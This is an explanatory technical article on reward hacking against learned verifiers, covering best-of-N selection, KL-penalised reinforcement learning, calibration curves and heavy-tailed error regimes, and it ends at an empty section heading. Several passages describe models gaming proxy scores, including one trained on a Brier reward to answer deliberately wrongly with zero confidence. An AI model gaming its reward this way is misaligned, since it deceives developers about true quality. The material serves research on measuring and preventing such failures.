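# Reward hacking through the most confident scores of learned verifiers

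## Learned verifiers, confidence scores and what happens when they are optimised

A learned verifier is a model trained to score answers for correctness or quality. Developers of large language models use these scores in two ways. They generate many answers to a question and keep the highest-scoring one, or they run reinforcement learning, which adjusts the answering model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases the verifier's output is a proxy score, a stand-in for the true reward, which is the correctness or quality the developer wants.

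A decent verifier scores most answers roughly correctly, but it gives some wrong answers very high scores. An optimiser selects for the highest scores, so under enough optimisation these wrong answers can make up much of the output. The true reward then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

### Four kinds of verifier

The most direct kind of learned verifier is a classifier that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 language models to do this for school maths problems. Their training labels came from the final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning counted as correct. In principle, a score of 0.9 should mean that nine in ten solutions with that score are correct, but nothing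 guarantees this for solutions unlike those in the training data.

A scalar reward model learns from comparisons instead. People, or a stronger model, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual construction, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), replaces the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a linear layer that outputs a single number. Training then fits that number, r, to the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that answer y beats answer y′ is

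$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) gives InstructGPT and HH-RLHF, both from 2022, as examples of this recipe. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every answer's score changes no prediction. A raw score of 8 therefore means nothing without the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and "confidence" in a reward model can only mean that one answer scores far above the alternatives.

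Generative judges keep the language model's ability to write. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. In a stronger version, the model first writes a check of the solution, and the score is the average "Yes" probability over 32 such checks. Many developers skip the training and prompt an off-the-shelf model to grade, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. A prompted judge may return only a verdict or a mark, in which case its confidence is just the mark. One reason for the generative design, according to another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), is that adding a scoring layer to a language model can distort what the model learned in pre-training.

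Finally, a rubric grader checks an answer against a list of explicit criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction, and combines the verdicts into one score, with full marks as the maximum. If each verdict is yes or no, the score doesn't show how close any verdict was to going the other way, and many answers can tie at full marks.

### Probabilities and the scores beneath them

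A classifier usually computes its probability p from an unbounded number z, the logit, using the same function σ as above, so p = σ(z) and z = log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, 0.9 to 2.2, 0.99 to 4.6 and 0.999 to 6.9. Near 1, tiny differences in probability therefore correspond to large differences in logit. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to the probability but 2.3 to the logit, about as much as going from 0.5 to 0.9.

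A learned verifier can give a wrong answer a score near 1, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. A man cancels a 60-dollar cable package and buys three streaming services, one for 10 dollars and two that cost 10 dollars each with a 20% discount for the pair. The candidate solution overlooks the word "each", prices the pair at 8 dollars instead of 16, and concludes that he saves 42 dollars instead of 34. A trained classifier scored this solution 0.999, a confident false positive. Their generative verifier, which wrote out the steps, found the error and scored the solution 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues chose the example to showcase their method, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

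### The two optimisers

Best-of-N selection leaves the answering model alone. The developer draws N answers y₁, …, y_N to a prompt x from a fixed model π₀, scores each with the verifier S, and returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le N} S(x, y_i).$$

Selection with a larger N optimises the score more strongly. Only the order of the scores matters, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?*, so the result is the same whether the verifier outputs probabilities or logits (rounding aside).

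Reinforcement learning does change the model. It samples answers, scores them, and updates the weights towards whatever scored well, over many rounds. To stop the model from drifting too far, developers often subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving its output distribution π away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[S(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

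The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new model and its probability under the starting model, averaged over answers from the new model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. The objective has a known exact solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(S/β) and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use this solution as an idealised stand-in for training.

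Unlike best-of-N, this solution depends on the scale of the score. Take β = 1 and two answers that the verifier rates at 0.99 and 0.999. If S is the logit, the second answer's multiplier is about ten times the first's. If S is the probability, the multipliers differ by less than 1%. The choice of scale can therefore greatly change how strongly optimisation favours the verifier's most confident answers, even though the verifier's errors are the same.

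KL divergence also roughly measures how much optimisation has taken place. For best-of-N, the standard formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 400 and about 10 at N = 60,000. The divergence grows slowly because selection can only return what the starting model already produces. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and many updates can make an answer common even if the starting model would almost never have written it.

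### What counts as reward hacking

A false positive is a wrong or poor answer that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that this rate varies widely. One language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of competition maths problems. A specialised maths reward model, tested on a different set, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

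Even at the lower error rate, a verifier can accept more wrong answers than correct ones. Suppose the second set of rates held on a hard problem that a model solves once in a hundred tries. Of 400 draws, about 4 would be correct and 396 wrong, and the verifier would accept two or three of the correct answers and about eight of the wrong ones. Whether a correct answer ranks first depends on how the verifier orders the answers it accepts, which the error rate doesn't measure.

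Skalse and colleagues (2022) formally defined reward hacking, calling a proxy hackable if, for some pair of models, one has the higher expected proxy score but the lower expected true reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when training moves between such a pair, for a verifier that either accepts or rejects each answer and accepts every correct one. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the proxy score is p and the true reward is p(1 − q). Reward hacking begins when the rise in q reduces correctness by more than the rise in p increases it, so false positives alone do not amount to reward hacking.

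To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose the verifier accepts 60% of a model's answers and a tenth of those are wrong, so that 54% of all answers are correct. Training then raises acceptance to 80%. If 25% of accepted answers are now wrong, correctness rises to 60%, even though false positives have more than tripled, from 6% of all answers to 20%. If 32.5% are wrong, correctness stays at 54%. This is a plateau, where the proxy score rises but the true reward stays flat. If 35% are wrong, correctness falls to 52%, which is reward hacking.

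The literature does not always distinguish reward hacking from a plateau. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training against a weak rubric grader, GPT-4o-mini. The grader's scores rose sharply, while scores from a reference panel of stronger judges improved much less and then levelled off. Despite the paper's title, this is a plateau in the sense used here. The difference matters in practice because training through a plateau wastes computing power, while reward hacking leaves the developer with a worse model than stopping earlier would have.

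A separate line of work uses "confidence reward hacking" for a problem with the answering model's stated confidence in its own answer, rather than a verifier's confidence in another model's answer. In that work, training rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Under a pure Brier score, a model that states confidence c loses (1 − c)² when it is right and c² when it is wrong. If it gets a question right half the time and states a confidence of 0.5, it loses 0.25 on average, but it loses nothing if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way got 0.03% of easy maths questions right, against 95.4% for the same model when rewarded only for correctness. Adding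 one point for a correct answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly, and accuracy returned to 95.3%. The failure came from the reward formula and did not require a verifier to mistake a wrong answer for a right one.

### The first measurements

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI came across the problem while trying to improve performance at maths. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a verifier to tell the right ones from the wrong. When they generated 100 new solutions and picked the one the verifier scored highest, the two 6-billion-parameter models together slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters.

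When they raised the number of candidates, accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then declined. They suggested that the benefits of search give way to "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". This was a conjecture, since they did not report inspecting the winning solutions, but another of their results fits it. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer worked better than using only the highest-scoring one. With 3,200 candidates, accuracy was highest when about 30 of them voted.

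*V-STaR* (2024), which trains a verifier on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, later showed a milder version of the effect. Its lead over a simple majority vote on GSM8K began to shrink slightly beyond 64 candidates, which is weaker evidence than a fall in accuracy. But in the same experiments, a conventional classifier-style verifier stopped searching effectively above 4 candidates.

Mapping the whole curve requires the true reward at every level of optimisation, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the source of true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised against the proxies and tracked the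 gold score.

The gold score rose and later fell under both optimisers. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b for fitted constants, they found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The first curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = a/2b and returns to the starting model's level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, so its fit beyond N = 1,000 was a prediction. Larger proxy models and more training data both improved gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

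They found that the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so adding it worked like stopping training early. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings, and most of their runs used no penalty. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable change in scores, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between the two methods.

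The design's obvious weakness is that the gold model is itself learned. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that proxy and gold models may share errors that humans would not make, and that the set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. The design has still proved useful for research. Aouad and colleagues repeated it in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and N up to 8,192, to study how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the best achievable gold score grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. More data of the same kind therefore allows more optimisation, but going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. Plain log M fitted almost as well for their smallest proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

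Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers drifting away from those the proxy was trained on. However, their curves average over all the answers an optimiser selects, so they cannot show which scores the verifier gave the bad ones. Later researchers, including Gui and colleagues, examine which part of the score range causes the fall.

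## Why selection reads only the top of the score range

As N grows, best-of-N selection picks its winner from an ever thinner slice at the top of the verifier's scores, so errors in that slice come to determine the outcome and errors lower down stop mattering. A short calculation makes this precise. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues used it in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) to work out how to choose N, and Gui and colleagues extended it in 2026 to find when extra draws begin to do harm.

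### From ranks to expected reward

For a given prompt and a fixed answering model, the score quantile u of an answer is its rank by score among all the answers the model might give, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An answer at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of the others. If no two answers tie, a random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, however the raw scores are distributed.

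If we draw N answers independently, the highest-scoring answer's quantile is at most u only if all N quantiles are, which happens with probability uᴺ. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the whole best-of-N distribution from this step. Differentiating uᴺ gives the probability density of the highest-scoring answer's quantile, N uᴺ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as N grows.

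The last ingredient is the calibration curve Q(u), the average true reward of answers at score quantile u. The draws are independent, so the fact that an answer beat the others carries no information about its quality beyond its own quantile. A winner at quantile u therefore has expected true reward Q(u). Averaging over where the winner might land gives the expected true reward of best-of-N:

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

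At N = 1, the density is flat and V(1) is the average over all answers. At N = 64, the winner falls below the 99th percentile only if all 64 draws do, which has probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53, so the winner comes from the top 1% of scores with probability of about 0.47. The identity also holds for an average over many prompts if Q(u) is the average of the prompts' curves.

If the developer breaks ties at random, each tied answer counts as having the average true reward of its group. Suppose a rubric grader gives full marks to a fifth of all answers. Q is then flat over the top fifth, and as N grows, the expected true reward of the selected answer approaches the average for full-mark answers, even if some of them are better.

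Best-of-N depends only on the ranks of the answers, because the raw score does not appear in the formula. Rescaling an overconfident verifier's outputs, so that 0.999 becomes 0.8, therefore leaves V(N) unchanged unless it reorders the answers to a prompt.

### A defect in one answer in a hundred

To see how much a small error at the top can do, take an invented verifier whose curve Q rises in a straight line from 0.2 to 0.8 over the lowest 99% of scores. In the top 1% the average true reward is only 0.1, because most of those answers are confident false positives. The integral then has a simple closed form:

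$$V(N) = 0.1 + 0.99^N \left(0.1 + 0.6\,\frac{N}{N+1}\right).$$

The table compares this verifier with one whose line carries on rising to the very top.

| N | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | V(N) with the defect | V(N) without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.496 | 0.503 |
| 9 | 9% | 0.685 | 0.745 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.463 | 0.797 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.153 | 0.804 |

With the defect, the true reward peaks at N = 9. From N = 56 onwards, best-of-N does worse than a single random draw.

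Averaged over all answers, the defect makes a difference of only 0.7 of a percentage point. If the true reward is correctness, the verifier ranks a right answer above a wrong one in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 70.2% without the defect. Developers usually grade reward models by pairwise accuracy, and on such a benchmark the two verifiers would look nearly equal.

Pairwise accuracy predicts the effect of selection only for small N. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that going from one draw to two improves accuracy exactly when the verifier ranks right answers above wrong ones in more than half of pairs. For very large N, the outcome depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the extreme top scores. A verifier can meet both conditions, only one, or neither, so as N grows, accuracy may rise throughout,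 fall throughout, dip before rising, or rise before falling. With the invented verifier, accuracy rises before falling.

### What one more draw is worth

The effect of a single extra draw explains where the peak comes from. A new answer changes the result only if it outscores the current best. It then moves the winner's quantile up, and the true reward changes by however much Q changes between the old quantile and the new one. The winner's quantile crosses a given level u if the first N draws all fell below u, with probability uᴺ, and the new one lands above it, with probability 1 − u. Adding up over all levels gives what Gui and colleagues call the marginal-value identity:

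$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u),$$

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at quantile u. The weight uᴺ(1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the hundredth draw mostly pays or costs according to the slope of Q around the 99th percentile.

In the example, the tenth draw gains 0.0055 from the rising part of the curve and loses 0.0064 at the drop, making it the first draw that does net harm. The second draw gains 0.101 and loses 0.007. The expected loss per draw hardly changes between the two, but the gain shrinks because the current best is already good by the tenth draw and a new draw rarely improves on it by much.

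Extra draws can reduce the expected true reward V only if Q falls somewhere, because otherwise every term in the marginal-value identity is zero or positive. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V also has at most one peak. Raising N by one multiplies the weight at quantile u by u, which shrinks the weights on the rising part of Q faster than those on the falling part, so once the losses outweigh the gains, they do so at every larger N. A developer who knows that Q has this shape can stop at the first N where another draw doesn't help, because no larger N will do better.

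Gui and colleagues prove a general version, which they call shape transfer: V has no more turning points than Q. Selection can smooth out a dip in the middle of the score range so that it doesn't appear in V, but a fall at the very top must eventually appear, because V(N) approaches the value of Q at the top as N grows.

A measured fall in true reward is therefore evidence of a downturn in Q. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports such a fall for a model that controls a robot. The verifier predicts where each candidate action would lead and scores the predicted path for safety and progress, while a physics simulator supplies the true reward. As N increased from 5 to 50, the proxy score of the selected actions kept rising while their true reward fell. If the candidates are independent draws, some of the actions this verifier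 scores highly must be worse on average than actions it scores lower.

V can have more than one turn even when the true reward is bounded, so the stronger result that Khalaf and colleagues state, that V has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward, is too broad. Suppose Q is 0.2 over the lowest half of scores, 0.8 from there to the 90th percentile, 0.2 up to the 99.9th, and 0.9 above that. V then rises to 0.56 at N = 3, falls to 0.24 around N = 43, and climbs back to 0.64 at N = 1,000. Stopping at the first unhelpful draw would miss the later recovery. Several turns can also arise in less contrived cases, such as Gui and colleagues' example of a test set that mixes easy prompts, whose curves peak early, with hard ones, whose curves peak late. They recommend looking at each group separately when this happens.

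### Defects that a finite pool cannot rule out

A defect confined to a small enough fraction of answers leaves no visible mark on V until N is large. Take two verifiers whose curves agree everywhere except in the top fraction d of scores. With probability (1 − d)ᴺ the winner comes from below that band, where the two curves are the same. Otherwise the expected rewards can differ by at most the full range of the true reward. For a true reward between 0 and 1, this gives the invisible-tail bound of Gui and colleagues:

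$$|V(N) - V'(N)| \;\le\; 1 - (1-d)^N \;\le\; N d.$$

If the defect affects one answer in 10,000, it can change the expected true reward by at most 0.01 at N = 100, 0.10 at N = 1,000, and 0.63 at N = 10,000. In general, a defect that affects a fraction d of answers has its full effect only once N is much larger than 1/d.

The peak can come at a much smaller N than 1/d, though. If the defect in the invented verifier covers the top 0.01% of scores instead of the top 1%, 1/d goes from 100 to 10,000, but the peak only moves from N = 9 to N = 92. By then, another draw gains so little from the rest of the curve that even a tiny expected loss outweighs it. The decline is gentle at first, from 0.787 at the peak to 0.733 at N = 1,000, and steep later, reaching 0.357 at N = 10,000. In practice, 1/d indicates the N at which the damage becomes severe.

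Khalaf and colleagues deliberately built a larger defect of this kind. They took 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt and set the proxy score equal to the true reward, except in a top band where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As N grew, the true reward of best-of-N rose and then fell. When the defect affected the top 5% of answers (1/d = 20), a less greedy way of choosing among the candidates gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N, starting at around N = 50.

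The same bound limits what a developer can learn from testing. Suppose the developer has K answers to a prompt, each with a score and a known true reward. Among N draws without replacement from this pool, the winner is the j-th lowest scorer with probability

$$\binom{j-1}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{K}{N}.$$

Weighting the true rewards by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of V(N) for every N up to K, but no guarantee beyond K. Gui and colleagues show that for any observed curve, there is another that matches it arbitrarily closely up to K yet falls back to the average over all answers as N grows. With K = 256, a defect in one answer in 25,600 moves V by at most 0.01 in the tested range, but at N = 100,000 the winner would come from the defective band 98% of the time. A curve that is still rising at N = 256 is therefore poor evidence about N = 100,000. Similarly, a curve that falls within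 the tested range might recover beyond it, as the step curve above does.

### The same weighting in KL-penalised training

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also concentrates on the top of the score range. As described earlier, the exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(S/β). If the scores of the starting model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each answer's score equals its quantile, and the trained model produces answers at quantile u with density proportional to exp(u/β).

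Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use this to calculate the cost of misranking. They write the proxy score as f(r*), where r* is the true reward and f is a function that may put the answers in the wrong order. Their Theorem 1 gives the trained model's expected true reward as a weighted average:

$$\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\, w(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\, dt}.$$

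Here f⁻¹(u), the true reward of answers with score u, replaces Q(u), and the weight w(u) replaces N uᴺ⁻¹. The theorem also shows that the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model depends only on β. A good verifier and a bad one produce the same divergence at the same β, so a developer who monitors only KL divergence can't tell them apart.

When optimisation is strong, 1/β has almost the same effect as N. At 1/β = 64, 47% of the trained model's answers come from the top 1% of scores, the same share as for best-of-N at N = 64. With the 1% defect described earlier, the expected true reward is 0.464 for the trained model and 0.463 for best-of-N. The KL divergences are 3.16 and 3.17 nats, respectively.

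*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that exponential weighting gives the highest possible win rate (the chance that an answer outscores one from the starting model) at each level of KL divergence, and that best-of-N is almost as good. Khalaf and colleagues found that setting N to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution brings best-of-N to within 0.007 nats of the exponential solution at the same expected proxy score.

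The KL figure for best-of-N comes from the standard formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which Beirami and colleagues proved is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that N draws rarely repeat one, as with long texts.

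### Which misrankings do the damage

Zhang and colleagues compare a verifier that reverses the order of the best c% of answers ("top c% wrong") with one that reverses the order of the worst c% ("worst c% wrong"). The table applies their formula with c = 50.

| 1/β | KL divergence (nats) | All answers in order | Worst 50% wrong | Top 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
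| 5 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 3.16 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The two faulty verifiers perform similarly under weak optimisation. Under strong optimisation, reversing the worst half barely lowers the score, while reversing the top half leaves it close to the starting model's 0.5, removing nearly all the benefit of training. Zhang and colleagues also find that a verifier can misgrade most answers and still approach the ideal result, as long as it ranks the top 10% correctly. Optimisation must be strong enough to reach that top 10%. With the worst 90% in reverse order, the formula gives a score of 0.49 at 1/β = 5 and 0.98 at 1/β = 64.

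They conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from inaccuracy in "high-reward regions". In the formula, however, the exponential weight depends on the proxy score, not the true reward, and the two can differ sharply. If a verifier reverses only the best 10% of answers, the expected true reward never falls below 0.9 under strong optimisation, because the answers it wrongly puts first are still better than the other 90%. If it instead moves the worst 1% of answers to the top and keeps the rest in order, the expected true reward at 1/β = 64 is 0.52, as bad as reversing the top half. These errors are harmful because the verifier gives its highest scores to the worst answers.

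The theorem assumes that the true reward of the starting model's answers is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Any continuous reward can be made uniform by replacing it with its rank among those answers, and the expected reward then equals the win rate under the true reward. This doesn't work when answers are either right or wrong, because the reward then takes only two values.

The derivation also assumes that the proxy score is a rearrangement of the true reward, with the same uniform distribution. Each level of quality then has exactly one score, whereas a real verifier often gives different scores to equally good answers. Replacing f⁻¹(u) with Q(u) removes this restriction, and the same derivation then works for right-or-wrong answers too, provided the scores are still uniform.

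The assumption that scores are uniform is harder to drop, because KL-penalised training, unlike best-of-N, depends on the scale of the scores. If most raw scores lie close together and a few lie far above them, those few gain much more weight than e^(u/β) would give them. A verifier that is safe for selection at N = 64 can therefore fail in training. The formula also describes the exact optimum of the penalised objective, which a real training run approaches gradually and may never reach.

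## Which errors make a very high score uninformative

Extra optimisation can lower the true reward only if the verifier gives its highest scores to answers that are worse, on average, than some it scores lower. Whether this happens depends on the verifier's errors. The simplest model of those errors writes the proxy score S as the true reward R plus an error ε,

$$S = R + \varepsilon,$$

and assumes that ε is independent of R. The verifier is then as likely to overrate a bad answer by a given amount as a good one.

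An answer with an extreme score may be very good, or the verifier may have overrated it by a lot. If the verifier's error is independent of the answer's quality, which explanation is more likely depends on how fast large errors become rare. A quantity that exceeds t with probability F̄(t) is heavy-tailed if e^{at}F̄(t) grows without limit for every a > 0, which means extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Power-law and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, while Gaussian and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

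### High proxy scores at almost no KL cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty protects training against such errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The paper proves that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, another model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

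The proof constructs this model. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c, and raise the total probability of answers scoring above t from F̄(t) to c/t. Scale the probabilities of all other answers down to make room. Each boosted answer scores more than t, so together they add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average score, however high t is. The cost is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,\bar F(t)}.$$

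As t rises, c/t shrinks and the logarithm grows. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product of c/t and the logarithm goes to zero.

Suppose, for example, that a fraction 1/t³ of the starting model's answers score above t, for every t ≥ 1. The average score is then 1.5. The table shows the result for c = 10.

| Threshold t | Answers above t, before | Answers above t, after | Average proxy score | KL divergence (nats) |
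|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

The true reward hardly moves, because the new model almost always answers as the old one did. In the last row, a true reward between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.00001. If the true reward has no upper limit but is light-tailed, its average also returns to the starting model's as the KL divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for a very high proxy score with no gain in true reward. This part of their argument holds even if the error depends on the true reward.

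The same construction fails with light tails. If the share of answers above t is e⁻ᵗ, raising the average score by c takes a KL divergence of about c nats, however high t is. With a Gaussian tail, the required divergence grows with t. A limit on KL divergence therefore also limits the average score. Kwa and colleagues also show that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward of the optimally trained model grows without limit as the penalty coefficient β goes to zero.

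The heavy-tailed result proves that bad models with excellent objective values exist, but not that training finds them. With heavy-tailed scores, the penalised objective has no maximum, because the exact solution would multiply each answer's probability by exp(S/β), and the average of those multipliers is infinite. The outcome then depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy score and the KL divergence both grow, which could leave room for the true reward to rise. They are more pessimistic about training that adjusts β to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, training can change the quality of the model's ordinary answers, how often it hacks the score, and how extreme each hack is. Once hacks supply most of the proxy score, making them more extreme raises it further, and the model can stay within the KL limit with the least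 loss of proxy score by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers.

Heavy-tailed errors also make selecting high-scoring answers ineffective when there is no KL term. Suppose the score is the true reward plus an error, and a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold t. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true reward of the kept answers returns to the overall average as t rises. (The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails, which power-law and log-normal errors meet.) Under these conditions, a very large score nearly always comes from a very large error, so it provides almost no information about the true reward.

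### Three regimes when the true reward is bounded

Correctness and most quality ratings have a maximum, so the true reward can't grow without limit. Gui and colleagues worked out where best-of-N ends up in this case. Their reasoning is easiest to follow when R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To reach a score s, a correct answer needs an error of s − 1 and a wrong answer needs an error of s. If μ is the share of all answers that are correct and p_ε is the probability density of the error, then

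$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)} = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{p_\varepsilon(s-1)}{p_\varepsilon(s)}.$$

Whether a very high score is informative depends on how much more likely the smaller error is than the larger one when both are extreme. With Gaussian errors, the ratio of the two densities grows without limit. With Laplace errors, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero, the ratio is constant. With heavy-tailed errors, it approaches one. The table gives the chance that an answer is correct for three error distributions with a scale parameter of 1, assuming 30% of all answers are correct.

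| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 54% | 57% |
| 5 | 97% | 54% | 48% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 54% | 39% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 54% | 31% |

In the last column, answers that score 2 are much better than answers that score 100, which are barely better than random draws. As N grows, best-of-N therefore improves at first and then loses almost all of that improvement.

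The same three regimes hold for any bounded true reward. Gaussian errors drive best-of-N towards the highest possible reward, Laplace errors make its reward plateau, and heavy-tailed errors return it to the starting average. Q never falls, whatever the distribution of the true reward, exactly when the logarithm of the error's density is concave (it never curves upwards). For any other error distribution, Q falls somewhere on some task with only two reward levels.

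El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had earlier found that the average true reward plateaus when errors are exponential. In their example the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the density of the error ε falls as e^(−5ε), the top 20% of answers by score have an average true reward of 0.81, and selecting a smaller share doesn't raise it. KL-penalised training on a perfect verifier also gives 0.81 at 1/β = 5, as in the earlier table, because both calculations weight each answer with true reward R by e^(5R). With exponential errors, then, stricter selection can do no better than a fixed, moderate amount of optimisation against a perfect verifier.

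The three regimes describe behavior at very large N, and some emerge slowly as N grows. With Gaussian errors and right-or-wrong answers, the failure rate shrinks more slowly than any power of N. With Student-t errors, the remaining advantage over a random draw eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom and smaller values mean heavier tails. At N = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, best-of-N performance rose and fell within 512 draws for every ν from 2.5 to 6, but was still improving at N = 512 for ν = 30.

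Heavy tails can also cause an early peak. Gui and colleagues calculate that when half of all answers are correct, accuracy peaks at N = 5 for ν = 1, at N = 11 for ν = 3, and at N = 22 to 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the size of the noise hardly changed these values, because it mainly affects the height of the peak.

A high overall correlation between score and true reward does not show which kind of errors the score has. For errors such as power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough rule that the share of answers selected should be no smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.99 this means keeping at least the top 14%, which is roughly as selective as best-of-N at N = 7. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors and the true reward are both Gaussian, their threshold at ρ = 0.99 is about one answer in 50 billion.

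Among the top-scoring answers, the correlation between score and true reward can also mislead. In the Gaussian case, it falls towards zero while the average true reward of the selected answers keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this a benign form of Goodhart's law in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. A developer who sees the correlation vanish may stop too early, so the average true reward at each score level is a better guide.

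Even a tiny fraction of heavy-tailed errors can make very high scores uninformative. If a verifier makes Gaussian errors on nearly all answers and heavy-tailed errors on the rest, the heavy-tailed errors eventually produce nearly all the extreme scores as N grows, and the average quality of the answers best-of-N selects falls back to its starting level. Making the fraction smaller only delays this, because a defect in few answers has little effect until N is large.

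### When errors are widest for bad answers

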